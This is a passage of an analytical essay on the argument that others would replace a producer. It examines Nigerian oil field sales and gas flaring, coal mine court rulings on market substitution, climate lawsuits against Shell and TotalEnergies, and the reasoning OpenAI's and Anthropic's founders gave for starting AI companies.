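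Evidence from the rest of the block makes the increase more credible. SkyTruth, an environmental group that works with satellite data, analysed flaring across OML 17 for Climate Home News, which published the results in February 2026. It found that flaring grew sevenfold across the block between 2020, Shell's last year, and 2024, and fifteenfold at the Oyigbo field. At Agbada, flaring doubled in the year of the sale and almost doubled again the next year. Nigerian government data analysed by Premium Times also show flaring from the block rising in 2023 and then by 140% in 2024. Maduabuchi Felix Achiele, a community leader in Oyigbo, said that flares had burned "once in a while" under Shell and now burned two to four times a week.

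Heirs Energies did not answer questions from either publication. Its chief executive has said elsewhere that the company doubled production without harming the environment. In December 2025, it announced an agreement with the state oil company to capture and sell gas from the block. If production had already doubled by 2024, the sevenfold increase in flaring means the company flared about three and a half times as much gas per barrel as Shell had. That supports the comparison premise, although 2020 was an unusual baseline because the pandemic disrupted oil production.

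Flaring accounts for only part of the harm from a barrel of oil, however. Nigeria produces about 1.6 million barrels a day, so it flares roughly 11 cubic metres of gas per barrel. The World Bank estimates that flaring worldwide emits the equivalent of 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate, flaring adds about 27 kg to the emissions of an average Nigerian barrel, while burning the oil itself releases about 430 kg. An owner who flares three and a half times as much raises the total by 15%, from 457 kg to about 525 kg.

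If the three sellers had closed such a field instead, owners who flare this much would have had to replace more than about 87% of the lost oil from elsewhere before total emissions rose. Flares that burn badly also release methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide, and Malek and colleagues think that worldwide emissions from flaring could be as high as 1 billion tonnes a year. At that figure, these owners' oil would cause 34% more emissions per barrel than the sellers' oil, and the break-even rate would be 75%. So even a large difference in flaring supports the replacement argument on climate grounds only if others would replace most of the lost oil. That depends on the oil market, and the sale of a field doesn't show whether it would happen.

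People who live next to the flares have more to lose from a bad owner and more to gain from closure. The sale brought them seven times as much flaring, with its heat, soot and noise. If the field had closed, oil from another country would have replaced its output without bringing smoke to Oyigbo.

### Fields that companies kept

Chicago Booth Review's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* (2025) summarises *Filling the Governance Gap*, a September 2024 working paper by Samuel Chang, Hans Christensen and Andrew McKinley of the University of Chicago. They used satellite data for 2012 to 2023 to follow oil blocks in North and West Africa whose operators had signed a World Bank pledge to end routine flaring by 2030. In the three years after signing, companies reduced flaring by 41% on the blocks they kept. Flaring rose by nearly 167% on the blocks they sold to companies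 that had not signed.

However, the signatories sold only 8% of their holdings, including 6% that went to non-signatories. If every block had flared the same amount at the start, the sales would have undone about a quarter of the improvement on the other blocks, and total flaring would still have fallen by about 28%. If the blocks sold to non-signatories had instead accounted for a fifth of the initial flaring, the increase there would have cancelled the whole reduction. Chang, Christensen and McKinley suggest that cleaning up the fields may have been cheaper than selling them because companies found it hard to get an acceptable price.

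The gap between 41% less and 167% more probably exaggerates the difference between the owners. Companies may have sold the blocks where reducing flaring was hardest, and the buyers may have pumped more oil. The study also doesn't prove that the pledge caused the reductions, since better equipment for capturing gas became available in the same years. Still, it supports keeping a field better than Umuechem does, because it shows owners who stayed and cut their flaring, though this support doesn't extend to an owner who stays and changes nothing.

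American factories show a smaller difference between owners. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (2025), Ran Duchin, Janet Gao and Qiping Xu found that companies under environmental pressure sold polluting plants in the United States to companies under less pressure, often business partners, and that pollution did not fall afterwards. The sellers got better environmental ratings and lower compliance costs. These results do not support the claim that buyers are worse. One possible reason for the contrast with Africa is that American regulators limit what any owner can do. Chang, Christensen and McKinley found the largest cuts in flaring in the African countries with the weakest regulation, where owners had the most freedom to differ.

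### The fields that Renaissance bought

In March 2025 Shell sold the rest of its onshore business in Nigeria, the Shell Petroleum Development Company, for $2.4 billion. The buyer was Renaissance, a group of mostly Nigerian companies that plans to double oil production by 2030. The research group Data Desk compared satellite records of flaring from the year before the sale and the year after, and Climate Home News published the results in May 2026. Daily flaring rose at 10 of the 13 blocks where the satellites detected any, fell at two and stayed the same at one. It rose by 93% at OML 28, by 390% at OML 21 and more than twentyfold at OML 32.

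These figures are less damning than they look. Renaissance said it had raised output by 100,000 barrels a day within six months, and producing more oil brings up more gas. Nigeria as a whole flared 8% more gas in 2025 and produced 8% more oil, so flaring per barrel hardly changed, according to World Bank data reported in The Rio Times' *Nigerian Oil Firms Back 2030 Flaring Pledge* (2026). Counting blocks also gives small and large flares equal weight, and the twentyfold rise may have started from a very low base. But a 390% increase is hard to explain by output alone. Renaissance replied that it has a multi-year plan to reduce flaring and sell the gas. Shell said it could not comment on operations under new owners.

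It is also unclear how much the owner changed. Shell says it designed the sale to keep the company and its environmental expertise intact, and that former Shell staff manage Renaissance. The Nigerian state oil company held 55% of the joint venture while Shell ran it with a 30% share, and it is still a partner. Many of the people who run the fields are the same, so if Renaissance does flare more per barrel, the most likely reasons are its production target and a shortage of money for gas-capturing equipment.

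Shell's climate record improved at once. Its remaining Nigerian assets had accounted for about half of the flaring in its oil and gas production in 2023, and shortly after the sale it announced that it had ended routine flaring worldwide. More than 60% of its emissions reductions between 2016 and 2023 came from selling assets. Being able to report lower emissions after a sale gives a company a motive to sell even to a bad buyer, since it would have to go on reporting the field's emissions if it kept the field out of concern about the buyer.

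### How careful Shell had been

The argument assumes a careful seller as well as a careless buyer, but Shell's record in the Niger Delta is poor. Two communities, Bille and Ogale, are suing Shell in England over oil pollution, and in April 2026 the court released redacted versions of 27 internal documents from 2008 to 2014. Amnesty International's *Nigeria: Lifting the Lid*, published with eight other campaign groups in July 2026, describes the documents.

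Thieves had drilled into Shell's pipelines and attached taps to steal oil, some of which they refined in makeshift camps. Shell's rules required it to remove the taps. In 2012, managers asked for an exemption for the Nigerian subsidiary, partly because removing all the taps would mean long shutdowns. Executives approved the exemption in March 2013. That month, a presentation for senior staff included the question "are we comfortable to continue producing, KNOWING that further environmental damage WILL occur?" Executives later extended the exemption to the end of 2016.

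The presentation gave Shell three options, which were to close pipelines for a few weeks at a time and tolerate the theft, spend months repairing every known tap, or take years to deal with the causes. Closing the Nembe Creek Trunk Line, a major pipeline to the coast, for one year would cost $194 million. Shell chose the first and cheapest option. It would shut a line only for significant leaks, which the presentation defined as more than 250 barrels in a month.

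Other documents describe ordinary neglect. Shell was supposed to replace some of its smaller pipelines every 15 years, but repaired them only when they broke. It had lost track of the location or condition of hundreds of wells. After Shell replaced the old Nembe Creek line in 2010, it left a section of about 80 km full of stagnant oil, and by 2014 the line had leaked six times.

Shell told Amnesty International that the group had quoted the documents selectively and given a misleading impression. On its website, Shell says that oil theft, sabotage and illegal refining caused the vast majority of the pollution, and that its subsidiary cleaned up spills from the joint venture's facilities whatever the cause. Shell attributed 132 of its 170 spills in 2012 to theft and sabotage. But technical experts who visited that November reported that Shell's staff found it hard to tell on site whether corrosion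 or theft had caused a leak, so the true share is uncertain.

Even if Shell is right about the thieves, it had some control over what they did, because they could only steal oil that Shell was pumping, through taps it had left in place. A Nigerian security force accused the company of complicity for that reason. In the break-even calculation, some of the thieves' pollution counts toward the entry effect, because it depended on Shell's decision to keep the oil flowing. Similarly, the cigarette makers whose exports supplied the smuggling they warned about contributed to the harm their rivals caused.

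The documents are a small part of what Shell has disclosed to the communities' lawyers, who had every reason to pick the most damaging ones. The court has not yet ruled on them, and the first trial is due in March 2027. The documents end in 2014, so they are better evidence about the sales of that period than about the sales of 2021 and 2025.

One of those earlier sales involved the new Nembe Creek line. Gaughran's *How Shell turned a leaking pipeline into profit*, published by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, describes how Shell sold the line and three oil blocks that depended on it to three companies registered only in 2013. Aiteo paid $1.7 billion for the pipeline and one of the blocks, OML 29. It borrowed $2 billion, a quarter of it from Shell, and had reportedly defaulted by 2019. Eroton bought another block, OML 18, partly with a loan from Shell's trading company, which also agreed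 to buy its oil.

The buyers did no better with the pipeline than Shell had, and they stopped using it in 2021–22. Eroton's production fell to zero at one point, and in 2023 it lost the right to operate its block. At Nembe Creek, in Aiteo's block, flaring was 54% higher in 2024 than in Shell's last full year, but production there had fallen sharply after a huge spill in 2021. So even a sale doesn't guarantee that the buyer will fully replace the seller's production. A buyer can be less careful than the seller and still do less damage in some years, because it can't keep production up.

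Shell flared less than the companies that took over several of its fields, but nobody has shown that it spilled less, and its own managers said it kept pumping when it knew that spills would follow. A public commitment is also not a reliable guide to what an owner does with the fields it keeps. TotalEnergies, another of the sellers at Umuechem, declared that it had ended routine flaring in Nigeria, but reporters later found gas burning day and night at its facilities, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria Renews 2030 Gas Flaring Pledge Despite Enforcement, Methane Monitoring Gaps* (2026). Some of that may have been non-routine flaring, which the law allows for safety, but neither the company nor the regulator explained it.

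### What a seller or a regulator could change

An owner that says any buyer would be worse partly controls whether that comes true, because it chooses the buyer and negotiates the contract. Shell says it considers a buyer's finances, operating culture and environmental performance. It also says it doesn't monitor a field after handing over control, which is odd for a company worried about what its replacement would do.

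Malek and colleagues want sellers to require buyers to report their emissions, limit flaring and methane leaks, and plug old wells. They also want banks to write these conditions into the deals they arrange. Eni told Energy Voice that it was working with the Environmental Defense Fund and other companies on methane clauses for joint agreements.

Shell would have been well placed to enforce such conditions. It offered Renaissance loans of up to $1.2 billion, and in the year after the sale it traded about 11 million barrels of oil, worth roughly $759 million, from the two export terminals it had given up. A lender can charge more interest if flaring rises, and a customer can refuse to renew a contract. Satellites measure flares whether or not the owner cooperates, so a seller could check compliance cheaply. Spills are harder to write into a contract, because the two sides would argue about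 whether thieves had caused them.

Conditions on a sale do little if the buyer can't afford to meet them, which is why clean-up funds matter. A January 2014 letter to Shell's chief executive put the cost of dismantling all of the joint venture's wells and pipelines at $10.9 billion, or about $14 billion in today's money. Renaissance took over only Shell's 30% share, and the joint venture had already sold some of the assets, so Amnesty International is too harsh in comparing the full cost with Renaissance's book value of $2.8 billion. But 30% of $14 billion is $4.2 billion, which is still more than Renaissance's book value or the price it paid, and it doesn't include cleaning up past spills.

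Amnesty International wants Shell and its partners to pay for the clean-up and put enough money for dismantling into a verified fund. A clean-up bond is similar in that the owner deposits money, or buys a guarantee, that the government can use if the owner fails to do the work. If Nigeria had required this before approving the sales, Shell could not have escaped the cost by finding a weaker buyer. In a 2013 internal presentation, Shell weighed passing all liability for past spills to buyers against paying for the clean-up itself, and asked whether it had "the appetite to take on this open-ended problem".

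A bond pays for damage at the end of a field's life but doesn't stop flaring while the field is producing. To stop flaring, the same limits would have to apply to every owner. Nigeria's Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 and regulations from 2023 require companies to plan how they will end flaring, but Premium Times found that one operator had admitted breaking two major requirements and had faced no known penalty. *The Legal Status Of Gas Flaring After The Petroleum Industry Act 2021* argues that companies can in effect still flare legally by paying a fee too low to deter them. Under rules like these, how much a field flares depends largely on what its owner does voluntarily. Kazakhstan, which has stricter rules, has reduced its flaring by 87% since 2012.

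## Coal mines in court and in market models

Unlike an oil company selling a field, a company that wants to open a coal mine does not choose its replacement. It claims that if the government refuses permission, mines elsewhere will supply the same amount of coal. Courts and economists call this market substitution. Critics call it the drug dealer's defence, after the dealer who says his customers would only buy from someone else.

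Politicians can claim in an interview, without giving any evidence, that another mine would fill the gap. That is harder in court, where opponents can challenge a new mine's permission and a judge may have to decide whether the claim has any support. Even so, the claim often succeeded in court for years. The legal research institute BIICL describes it as a historical barrier to proving causation in climate cases, because a mine that merely replaces another adds nothing to global emissions.

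### How much coal others would replace

An economics article in The Conversation explains why the defence works for drug dealers. Selling drugs on the street takes little skill and pays more than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes over. Coal mines vary more. Some can cover their costs even when coal is cheap, while others need a high price. If a low-cost mine closes, a higher-cost one has to replace its coal, so the price rises and people buy somewhat less.

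The size of this effect depends on two numbers, which economists call elasticities. The first, *e_s*, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The other, *e_d*, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. When one producer withdraws a small amount of coal, the price rises until the extra output and the reduced purchases together make up for the missing coal. Both respond to the same rise in price, so other producers' share of the gap is

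replacement rate = *e_s* / (*e_s* + *e_d*)

Suppose the world buys 1,000 million tonnes of coal a year, *e_s* is 1 and *e_d* is 0.5. If a producer withdraws 15 million tonnes, the price rises by 1%. Other producers then mine about 10 million tonnes more, replacing two thirds of the withdrawn coal, and buyers buy 5 million tonnes less.

The table gives the result for other elasticities. The last column shows how much more the replacement coal would have to emit than the withdrawn coal for the withdrawal to increase total emissions.

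| Producers' response (*e_s*) | Buyers' response (*e_d*) | Replacement rate | Extra emissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 200% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% | 10% |

The replacement rate reaches 100% only in the extreme cases where buyers ignore the price completely (*e_d* = 0) or other producers can expand without any increase in cost, as street dealers can. A group of producers that adjusted its output to hold the price steady would have the same effect while it had spare capacity. That is a more serious possibility for oil, where some governments manage output with the price in mind, than for coal.

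The replacement rate does not depend on how small the cut is. If a mine supplies a thousandth of the world's coal, closing it will raise the price too little for anyone to notice. But the rise applies to every tonne sold, and buyers' tiny reductions add up to the same fraction of the missing coal as they would after a larger cut. Some buyers may not react to such a small change, but then the few closures that push the price past the point where they do react will have a larger effect. An invisible effect on the world market therefore does not show that other producers have replaced all of a mine's output.

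The replacement rate is lower when a very large producer cuts its output, because fewer other producers remain to respond. If that producer has half of the market and the elasticities are the same as in the example, the rate falls from 67% to 50%. A government that restricts a whole country's coal can therefore expect a lower rate than the owner of one mine.

Both elasticities change over time. In the first few months, mines can't expand much and power stations can't switch fuel. Over ten years, companies can open new mines, which raises the replacement rate, but electricity companies can also build wind farms instead of coal plants, which lowers it. The Conversation expects less replacement in the long run because most large banks and insurers now refuse to finance or insure new coal. That is plausible, but it assumes that the replacement argument doesn't hold for finance, where other lenders,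 such as state-owned banks, could step in.

The fall in emissions also depends on what people burn instead. In the example, a third of the coal goes unburned. If higher coal prices lead buyers to replace that third with gas that emits half as much, emissions fall by only a sixth.

### Published estimates

Most of the well-known estimates are for oil. In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014), Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the proposed pipeline from Canada's oil sands to the United States would increase world consumption by 0.6 barrels, a replacement rate of 40%. They estimated that the pipeline would add between almost nothing and 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, depending on how much it increased oil production. The State Department had estimated 1 to 27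 million tonnes, without counting the effect on the world oil price.

Taran Fæhn and colleagues (2017), in *Climate policies in a fossil fuel producing country*, asked how Norway could most cheaply reduce global emissions by acting at home. In their model, the cheapest approach was to get about two thirds of the reduction from producing less oil and the rest from cutting emissions within Norway. Producing less oil would not have reduced global emissions if other countries had replaced every barrel.

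A wider range appears in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal's judgment in a climate case against Shell. Erickson and another climate researcher, Green, gave evidence for the environmental groups suing the company. They cited research finding that if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for each unit of American production lost. Other producers would therefore replace 40% to 80% of the lost production.

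Supply cuts look much less favourable at the high end of that range. At 80% replacement, a government has to give up five tonnes of production to keep one tonne unburned, and it loses the jobs and taxes from all five. The policy still reduces emissions, but another policy might do so more cheaply.

These figures come from models, not from measurements of what happened after a producer withdrew, and they depend mainly on the elasticities the modellers chose. Two of them are for oil rather than coal, and the third is for fossil fuels in general. They are good evidence against complete replacement, because ordinary assumptions about buyers rule it out, but a company could reasonably dispute whether the replacement rate for its own product was nearer 40% or 80%.

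### The claim that Australian coal is cleaner

Australian politicians often add that the replacement would be worse. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the newspaper The Australian that replacing his country's resources with "less clean" ones from elsewhere would raise global emissions. That is true only if the replacement rate exceeds the break-even rate.

Under the formula above, emissions rise only if the extra emissions of the replacement coal, as a fraction, are greater than *e_d* divided by *e_s*. If foreign coal emits 10% more, other producers must respond to price more than ten times as strongly as buyers do for emissions to rise. If it emits 50% more, as Albanese's predecessor Scott Morrison claimed, they must respond more than twice as strongly. In the worked example they respond exactly twice as strongly, so even on Morrison's figure closing the Australian mine would leave total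 emissions unchanged.

At the 40% to 80% replacement rates in the research cited at The Hague, foreign coal would have to emit between 25% and 150% more than the coal it replaces to cancel the emissions saved. The comparison has to be per unit of useful energy, since a power station needs more tonnes of poor coal to produce the same electricity, and it has to include methane that leaks during mining. A gassy mine loses some of its advantage even if its coal burns well.

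Anyone making the claim also has to know which coal would replace theirs, because Australia and its competitors each have a range of mines. The Land Court of Queensland rejected Waratah's claim on this point because it expected the mine to displace coal much like Waratah's own.

The claim is more convincing when the choice is between gas and coal. The Hague Court of Appeal pointed out that a company that starts selling gas to a customer who used to burn coal increases the emissions from its own products but may reduce global emissions. A gas-fired power station emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as a coal-fired one for the same electricity. A gas producer's withdrawal would therefore raise emissions if coal replaced more than about half of the lost energy. That threshold would be lower if other gas companies replaced some of the rest. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines reduce the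 advantage of gas over coal. A gas seller would have to show that its customers would otherwise turn to coal, rather than to another gas supplier or to wind and solar power.

### Judges who reviewed an official's decision

Courts have often ruled on coal mines without deciding whether the market substitution argument was true. *Climate change in court* (Pursuit, University of Melbourne, 2019) explains the distinction behind this. In a merits review, the court takes the place of the original decision-maker and asks what the best decision would be. In a judicial review, it asks only whether the official stayed within the law, for instance by considering everything the statute required. A minister can therefore win a judicial review even if the judge would have made a different forecast.

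The 2016 case about the Carmichael mine in Queensland was of the second kind. Environmentalists challenged the federal environment minister's approval of the mine, which the Indian company Adani planned as the largest coal mine in the Southern Hemisphere. Pursuit reports that the judge was not persuaded that the mine would have a net effect on global emissions. But he only had to decide whether the minister was entitled to treat the net effect as uncertain, not how coal buyers and other mines would respond. He upheld the approval.

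The Living Wonders cases, named after the places and species campaigners wanted to protect, had a similar result. A Queensland environmental group challenged decisions by a later environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, who had relied partly on market substitution in clearing the way for two export coal mines. The Federal Court dismissed the cases in 2023, and three judges dismissed the appeals in May 2024. They too were judging whether the minister had applied the national environment act lawfully, and they remarked that the act was poorly suited to threats such as climate change. At the time of Pursuit's article, none of the act's 527 provisions mentioned climate change.

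These rulings are therefore weak evidence that other mines would replace the coal. They show that Australian law let a minister assume it. The Conversation suggests that Plibersek could instead have defended the mines by saying that Australians were unwilling to bear the short-term costs of giving up coal. That would have been a political judgment for voters to accept or reject, whereas economists can test whether buyers would get the coal from other mines.

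A court reviewing an official's reasoning can also rule against a mine. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), an American appeals court considered four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases out federal land, had said that refusing the leases would make no difference to emissions because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. American law required the bureau to compare the effects of granting and refusing the leases. According to Pursuit, the court considered this assumption of perfect substitution irrational and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand.

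The judges sent the analysis back to the bureau without cancelling the leases or calculating a replacement rate themselves. They might have accepted an estimate of 80% replacement even if the bureau had still granted the leases, because the law required it to study the consequences of its decision but not to choose the option with the lowest emissions. The ruling therefore rejected the strongest version of the claim but established less than campaigners may have hoped.

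### Judges who asked the company for proof

In February 2019, the Land and Environment Court in New South Wales went further. Gloucester Resources wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coking coal, used to make steel, over 16 years at a site called Rocky Hill. State planners had refused, and the company appealed. Because the appeal was a merits review, Chief Judge Brian Preston had to decide for himself whether the mine should go ahead.

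The company argued that if it did not mine the coal, someone in a country such as India or Indonesia would. In *NSW Court's ruling on climate change raises concerns for coal industry*, Zillmann and McCredie describe the judge's three reasons for rejecting this. The company had not shown that refusal would lead to a new mine abroad. Other countries were also trying to cut emissions, so nobody could assume that they would approve one. And existing Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal.

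That last reason helps the mine's opponents less than it seems to. If existing mines would dig up more coal to meet the demand, they would replace some or all of Rocky Hill's output, and the coal would still end up in a steelworks. The finding does weaken the company's claim that the replacement would come from a new and perhaps dirtier mine in another country. But showing that refusing permission would reduce emissions also requires evidence that existing mines could expand only at a higher cost, or that steelmakers would use less coal if its price rose.

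Preston didn't need that evidence, because the company had to prove its claim and hadn't. He also objected to the argument in principle. As Pursuit quotes him, a "hypothetical but uncertain alternative development" is no reason to approve a development that will certainly do unacceptable harm. That objection would stand even if the company had produced a good forecast, so one cannot read the ruling as a finding that the replacement rate was low.

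Zillmann and McCredie, partners in a commercial law firm, stress that Preston would have refused the mine even if he had accepted market substitution, because of its noise, dust, appearance and effect on the local community. They were surprised that he rejected the argument, since courts in Queensland had generally accepted it, and they note that he did not cite those cases. His ruling did not bind those courts, but by 2022 Queensland's Land Court had also rejected the argument, in the Waratah case.

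A 2024 English judgment shows what a company would have to prove. The government had given West Cumbria Mining planning permission for a coal mine near Whitehaven, in north-west England. DLA Piper's *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024) explains that the company wanted the environmental assessment to leave out the emissions from burning its coal. The company argued that steelmakers would use this coal in place of coal from the United States, so the mine would have no net effect.

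Earlier that year, in *Finch*, the Supreme Court had ruled that an environmental assessment for an oil well had to cover the emissions from burning the oil, because burning was inevitable. The High Court applied this to coal. It said that a developer could legally rely on market substitution, but only if it demonstrated this in a detailed assessment. West Cumbria Mining had not done that. In particular, nobody had considered that the American mines might keep producing and sell their coal to someone else.

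This is the same calculation in reverse. A new mine lowers the world price slightly, so other producers cut back and buyers use more. With the elasticities in the worked example, each extra tonne from Cumbria would lead other mines to produce two thirds of a tonne less, and the world would burn a third of a tonne more. The company's argument required other mines to cut a whole tonne. It could not prove this by showing that some steelworks would switch from American to English coal, because the American mines would still have that coal to sell to others.

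DLA Piper calls the standard of proof "very high and potentially insurmountable", and says no developer had yet met it. A developer that tried would have to study its emissions in enough detail to complete most of the assessment it wanted to avoid. Friends of the Earth won the case on this ground and others. Like the American ruling, though, the judgment was about what officials had to examine before giving permission, so a minister who had examined the emissions could still have decided that the jobs outweighed them.

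### Lawsuits against companies

Since these cases, environmental groups have increasingly sued companies directly. *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Grantham Research Institute in London, examines ten such cases in eight jurisdictions, covering documents up to March 2026. It lists market substitution as a defence in three of them, the cases against Shell, TotalEnergies and the Swiss cement maker Holcim. It lists another defence, that responsibility for climate change is spread across society, in six of the ten.

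Three in ten is not a reliable estimate of how often companies use the argument. Walker-Crawford and colleagues chose cases with a broad strategic aim and a lot of discussion of climate science, and they describe those they list as examples. In several of the ten, the claimants want compensation for past emissions. Market substitution is less useful to companies in those cases because it mostly concerns what would happen if they sold less in future. The study also includes no cases about Australian mines, where the argument has been most common.

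The results have differed. In December 2025 a court in Zug agreed to hear a case that people from Pari, an Indonesian island threatened by rising seas, had brought against Holcim. Holcim said that if it had to reduce its emissions, other cement companies would emit more. The court answered that the existence of other emitters did not affect the merits of the claim. But the court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and it had not heard evidence about how cement buyers would respond. Holcim has appealed.

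Walker-Crawford and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different ideas of responsibility. Claimants tend to argue that a company has a duty not to cause foreseeable harm, whatever others do, while companies ask whether an order would reduce total emissions. A court that accepts the claimants' view hardly needs to know the replacement rate. Courts have been more willing to reject the separate claim that one company's emissions are too small to matter. A German court held that the energy company RWE could in principle be liable, although it was responsible for only about 0.38% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

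A Paris court ruled on 25 June 2026 that TotalEnergies must include the emissions from its customers' use of oil and gas in the plan that French law requires it to publish on serious risks. Boursorama's *TotalEnergies sommé par la justice de prendre en compte ses émissions indirectes* (2026) reports that those emissions came to 335 million tonnes in 2025. The claimants had also asked for production cuts of 37% for oil and 25% for gas by 2030, but the judges said the law didn't allow them to set such targets. The court therefore didn't need to estimate how much of that oil and gas other producers would have supplied. TotalEnergies has appealed, according to Offshore's *TotalEnergies appeals Paris court ruling on climate change obligations* (2026).

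### Shell and the oil it resells

The defence did best in a case about reselling fuel rather than mining or drilling. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell together with other groups. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers' use of its products, by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. Shell appealed, and the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024.

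The court's main reason for refusing to set a target for customers' emissions was that climate scientists had not agreed on a percentage for an individual oil company. Market substitution was an additional reason. Only about a third of Shell's reported customer emissions came from oil and gas that Shell had produced itself. The rest came from fuel that it bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore have met a 45% target by giving up part of its resale business, without closing any wells. The other producers would still have pumped the oil, and another trader would have sold it.

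Shell's expert, the economist Richard Druce, supported this with the example of Enron, a large energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. He found that the effects of its collapse on the spot market, where traders buy oil for immediate delivery, lasted only a few months. Milieudefensie replied that Shell was much harder to replace, because its trading arm also had tankers, refineries, storage and finance. The judges answered that Shell could sell less fuel and still hire out those services to whoever took over the sales.

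They were probably right about resale. A trader who takes over from Shell doesn't need a more expensive oil field, so the price probably wouldn't rise much. In the formula, *e_s* is very large, and the replacement rate is close to 100%, as it is for street dealers.

However, the court did not find as a fact that others would replace all of Shell's sales. Dutch law required the claimants to show that the order would bring them some benefit, and the judges concluded that they had not. TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* quotes the court saying more simply that other companies "would then take over that trade". With so little direct evidence available, the side that had to prove its claim lost in both cases. The company at Rocky Hill had to prove that others would replace its coal, and the environmental groups at The Hague had to prove that others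 would not fully replace Shell's sales.

The judges set aside the research on American licences partly because it concerned production rather than sales, which was a fair objection. They also said that restricting a whole region was very different from restricting one company. This objection is weaker, because although a small producer's cut raises the price less, it still reduces oil consumption by about the same fraction of the amount cut.

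The court was much less sympathetic to Shell on production. It said that a limit on production would be harder for other companies to make up for than a limit on sales. It also thought it plausible that meeting climate goals would require limits on the supply of fossil fuels, and said that Shell's planned investments in new fields might conflict with its duty of care, though nobody had asked it to rule on those investments. Shell expected to spend about $40 billion on producing oil and gas between 2023 and 2025, and another $60 billion by 2030, with more than half going to fields that were not yet in production.

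A simple replacement rate also leaves out how new fields make it harder for renewable energy to compete. Once a company has paid for wells, pipelines and terminals, running them costs relatively little, so it has a reason to keep selling cheap fuel for decades. The court noted that Shell had not disputed that this could happen, and had told investors in 2014 that long-lived equipment would slow the move away from fossil fuels.

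Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing in May 2026. Shell still argues that other companies would supply the oil and gas. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak* reports Milieudefensie's reply that Shell contradicts itself, because it also says that an order to cut emissions would seriously endanger energy security. If other companies replaced everything, customers would have as much fuel as before. Shell could answer that the new suppliers might be less reliable or controlled by hostile governments, but that would be a change in who sells the fuel, not a shortage. The larger the shortage Shell warns of, the lower the replacement rate it implies.

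The Supreme Court had still not ruled by 13 October 2026, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026), on a website critical of Shell. If it upholds the appeal judgment, Milieudefensie can still pursue a second case, which demands that Shell stop opening new oil and gas fields. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* reports that the group has already begun that case. Shell could not comply with such an order by reselling less of other companies' oil. To use the market substitution argument again, it would have to claim that rival producers would replace the output of its own undeveloped fields, and the research that the judges set aside in 2024 would be much more relevant.

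## Founding OpenAI and Anthropic to get there before others

The coal and oil companies were already in business when they argued that others would replace them. OpenAI's founders used the same argument to start a new company, and the argument is harder to defend in that case. Founders have to account for the full effect of adding a company, so they have to show that theirs would mostly take the place of worse ones.

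### What the founders wrote

Many of the founders' private emails became public after Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Google was then the leading company in AI research and had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014.

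Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit, and said the project would support all regulation.

Altman assumed the replacement rate was 1, at least in the long run. He didn't explain why Google would be worse, and he didn't discuss timing. Even if nobody could prevent AI forever, a new competitor might make it arrive several years sooner.

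In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk explained his objection to Google. He told OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had written that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months.

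Musk complained more about power than about carelessness. The two problems need different remedies, because even a very careful company might use AI to dominate everyone else. Adding competitors could make domination less likely but accidents more likely.

By September 2017 Musk's colleagues had the same worry about him. While the founders were negotiating over a new company, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could create one. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk replied that he would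 stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

All founders who rely on the comparison premise are comparing an existing company with one that doesn't exist yet, and they can't know who will control the new company when it succeeds.

In April 2018, soon after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Under the conduct test this counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company that only wants to keep out careless rivals should be glad to make way for a careful one. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and it still competes with Google and Anthropic.

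Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) doesn't name OpenAI or any other company as careless, though readers who knew that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI could infer their opinion of it. The document warns that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI systems, but its main argument is that safety research needs large models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Ordinary customer access isn't enough for this research, because researchers need to train models and look inside them. Anthropic concluded that the world needed an organisation that could work with large models and still put safety first.

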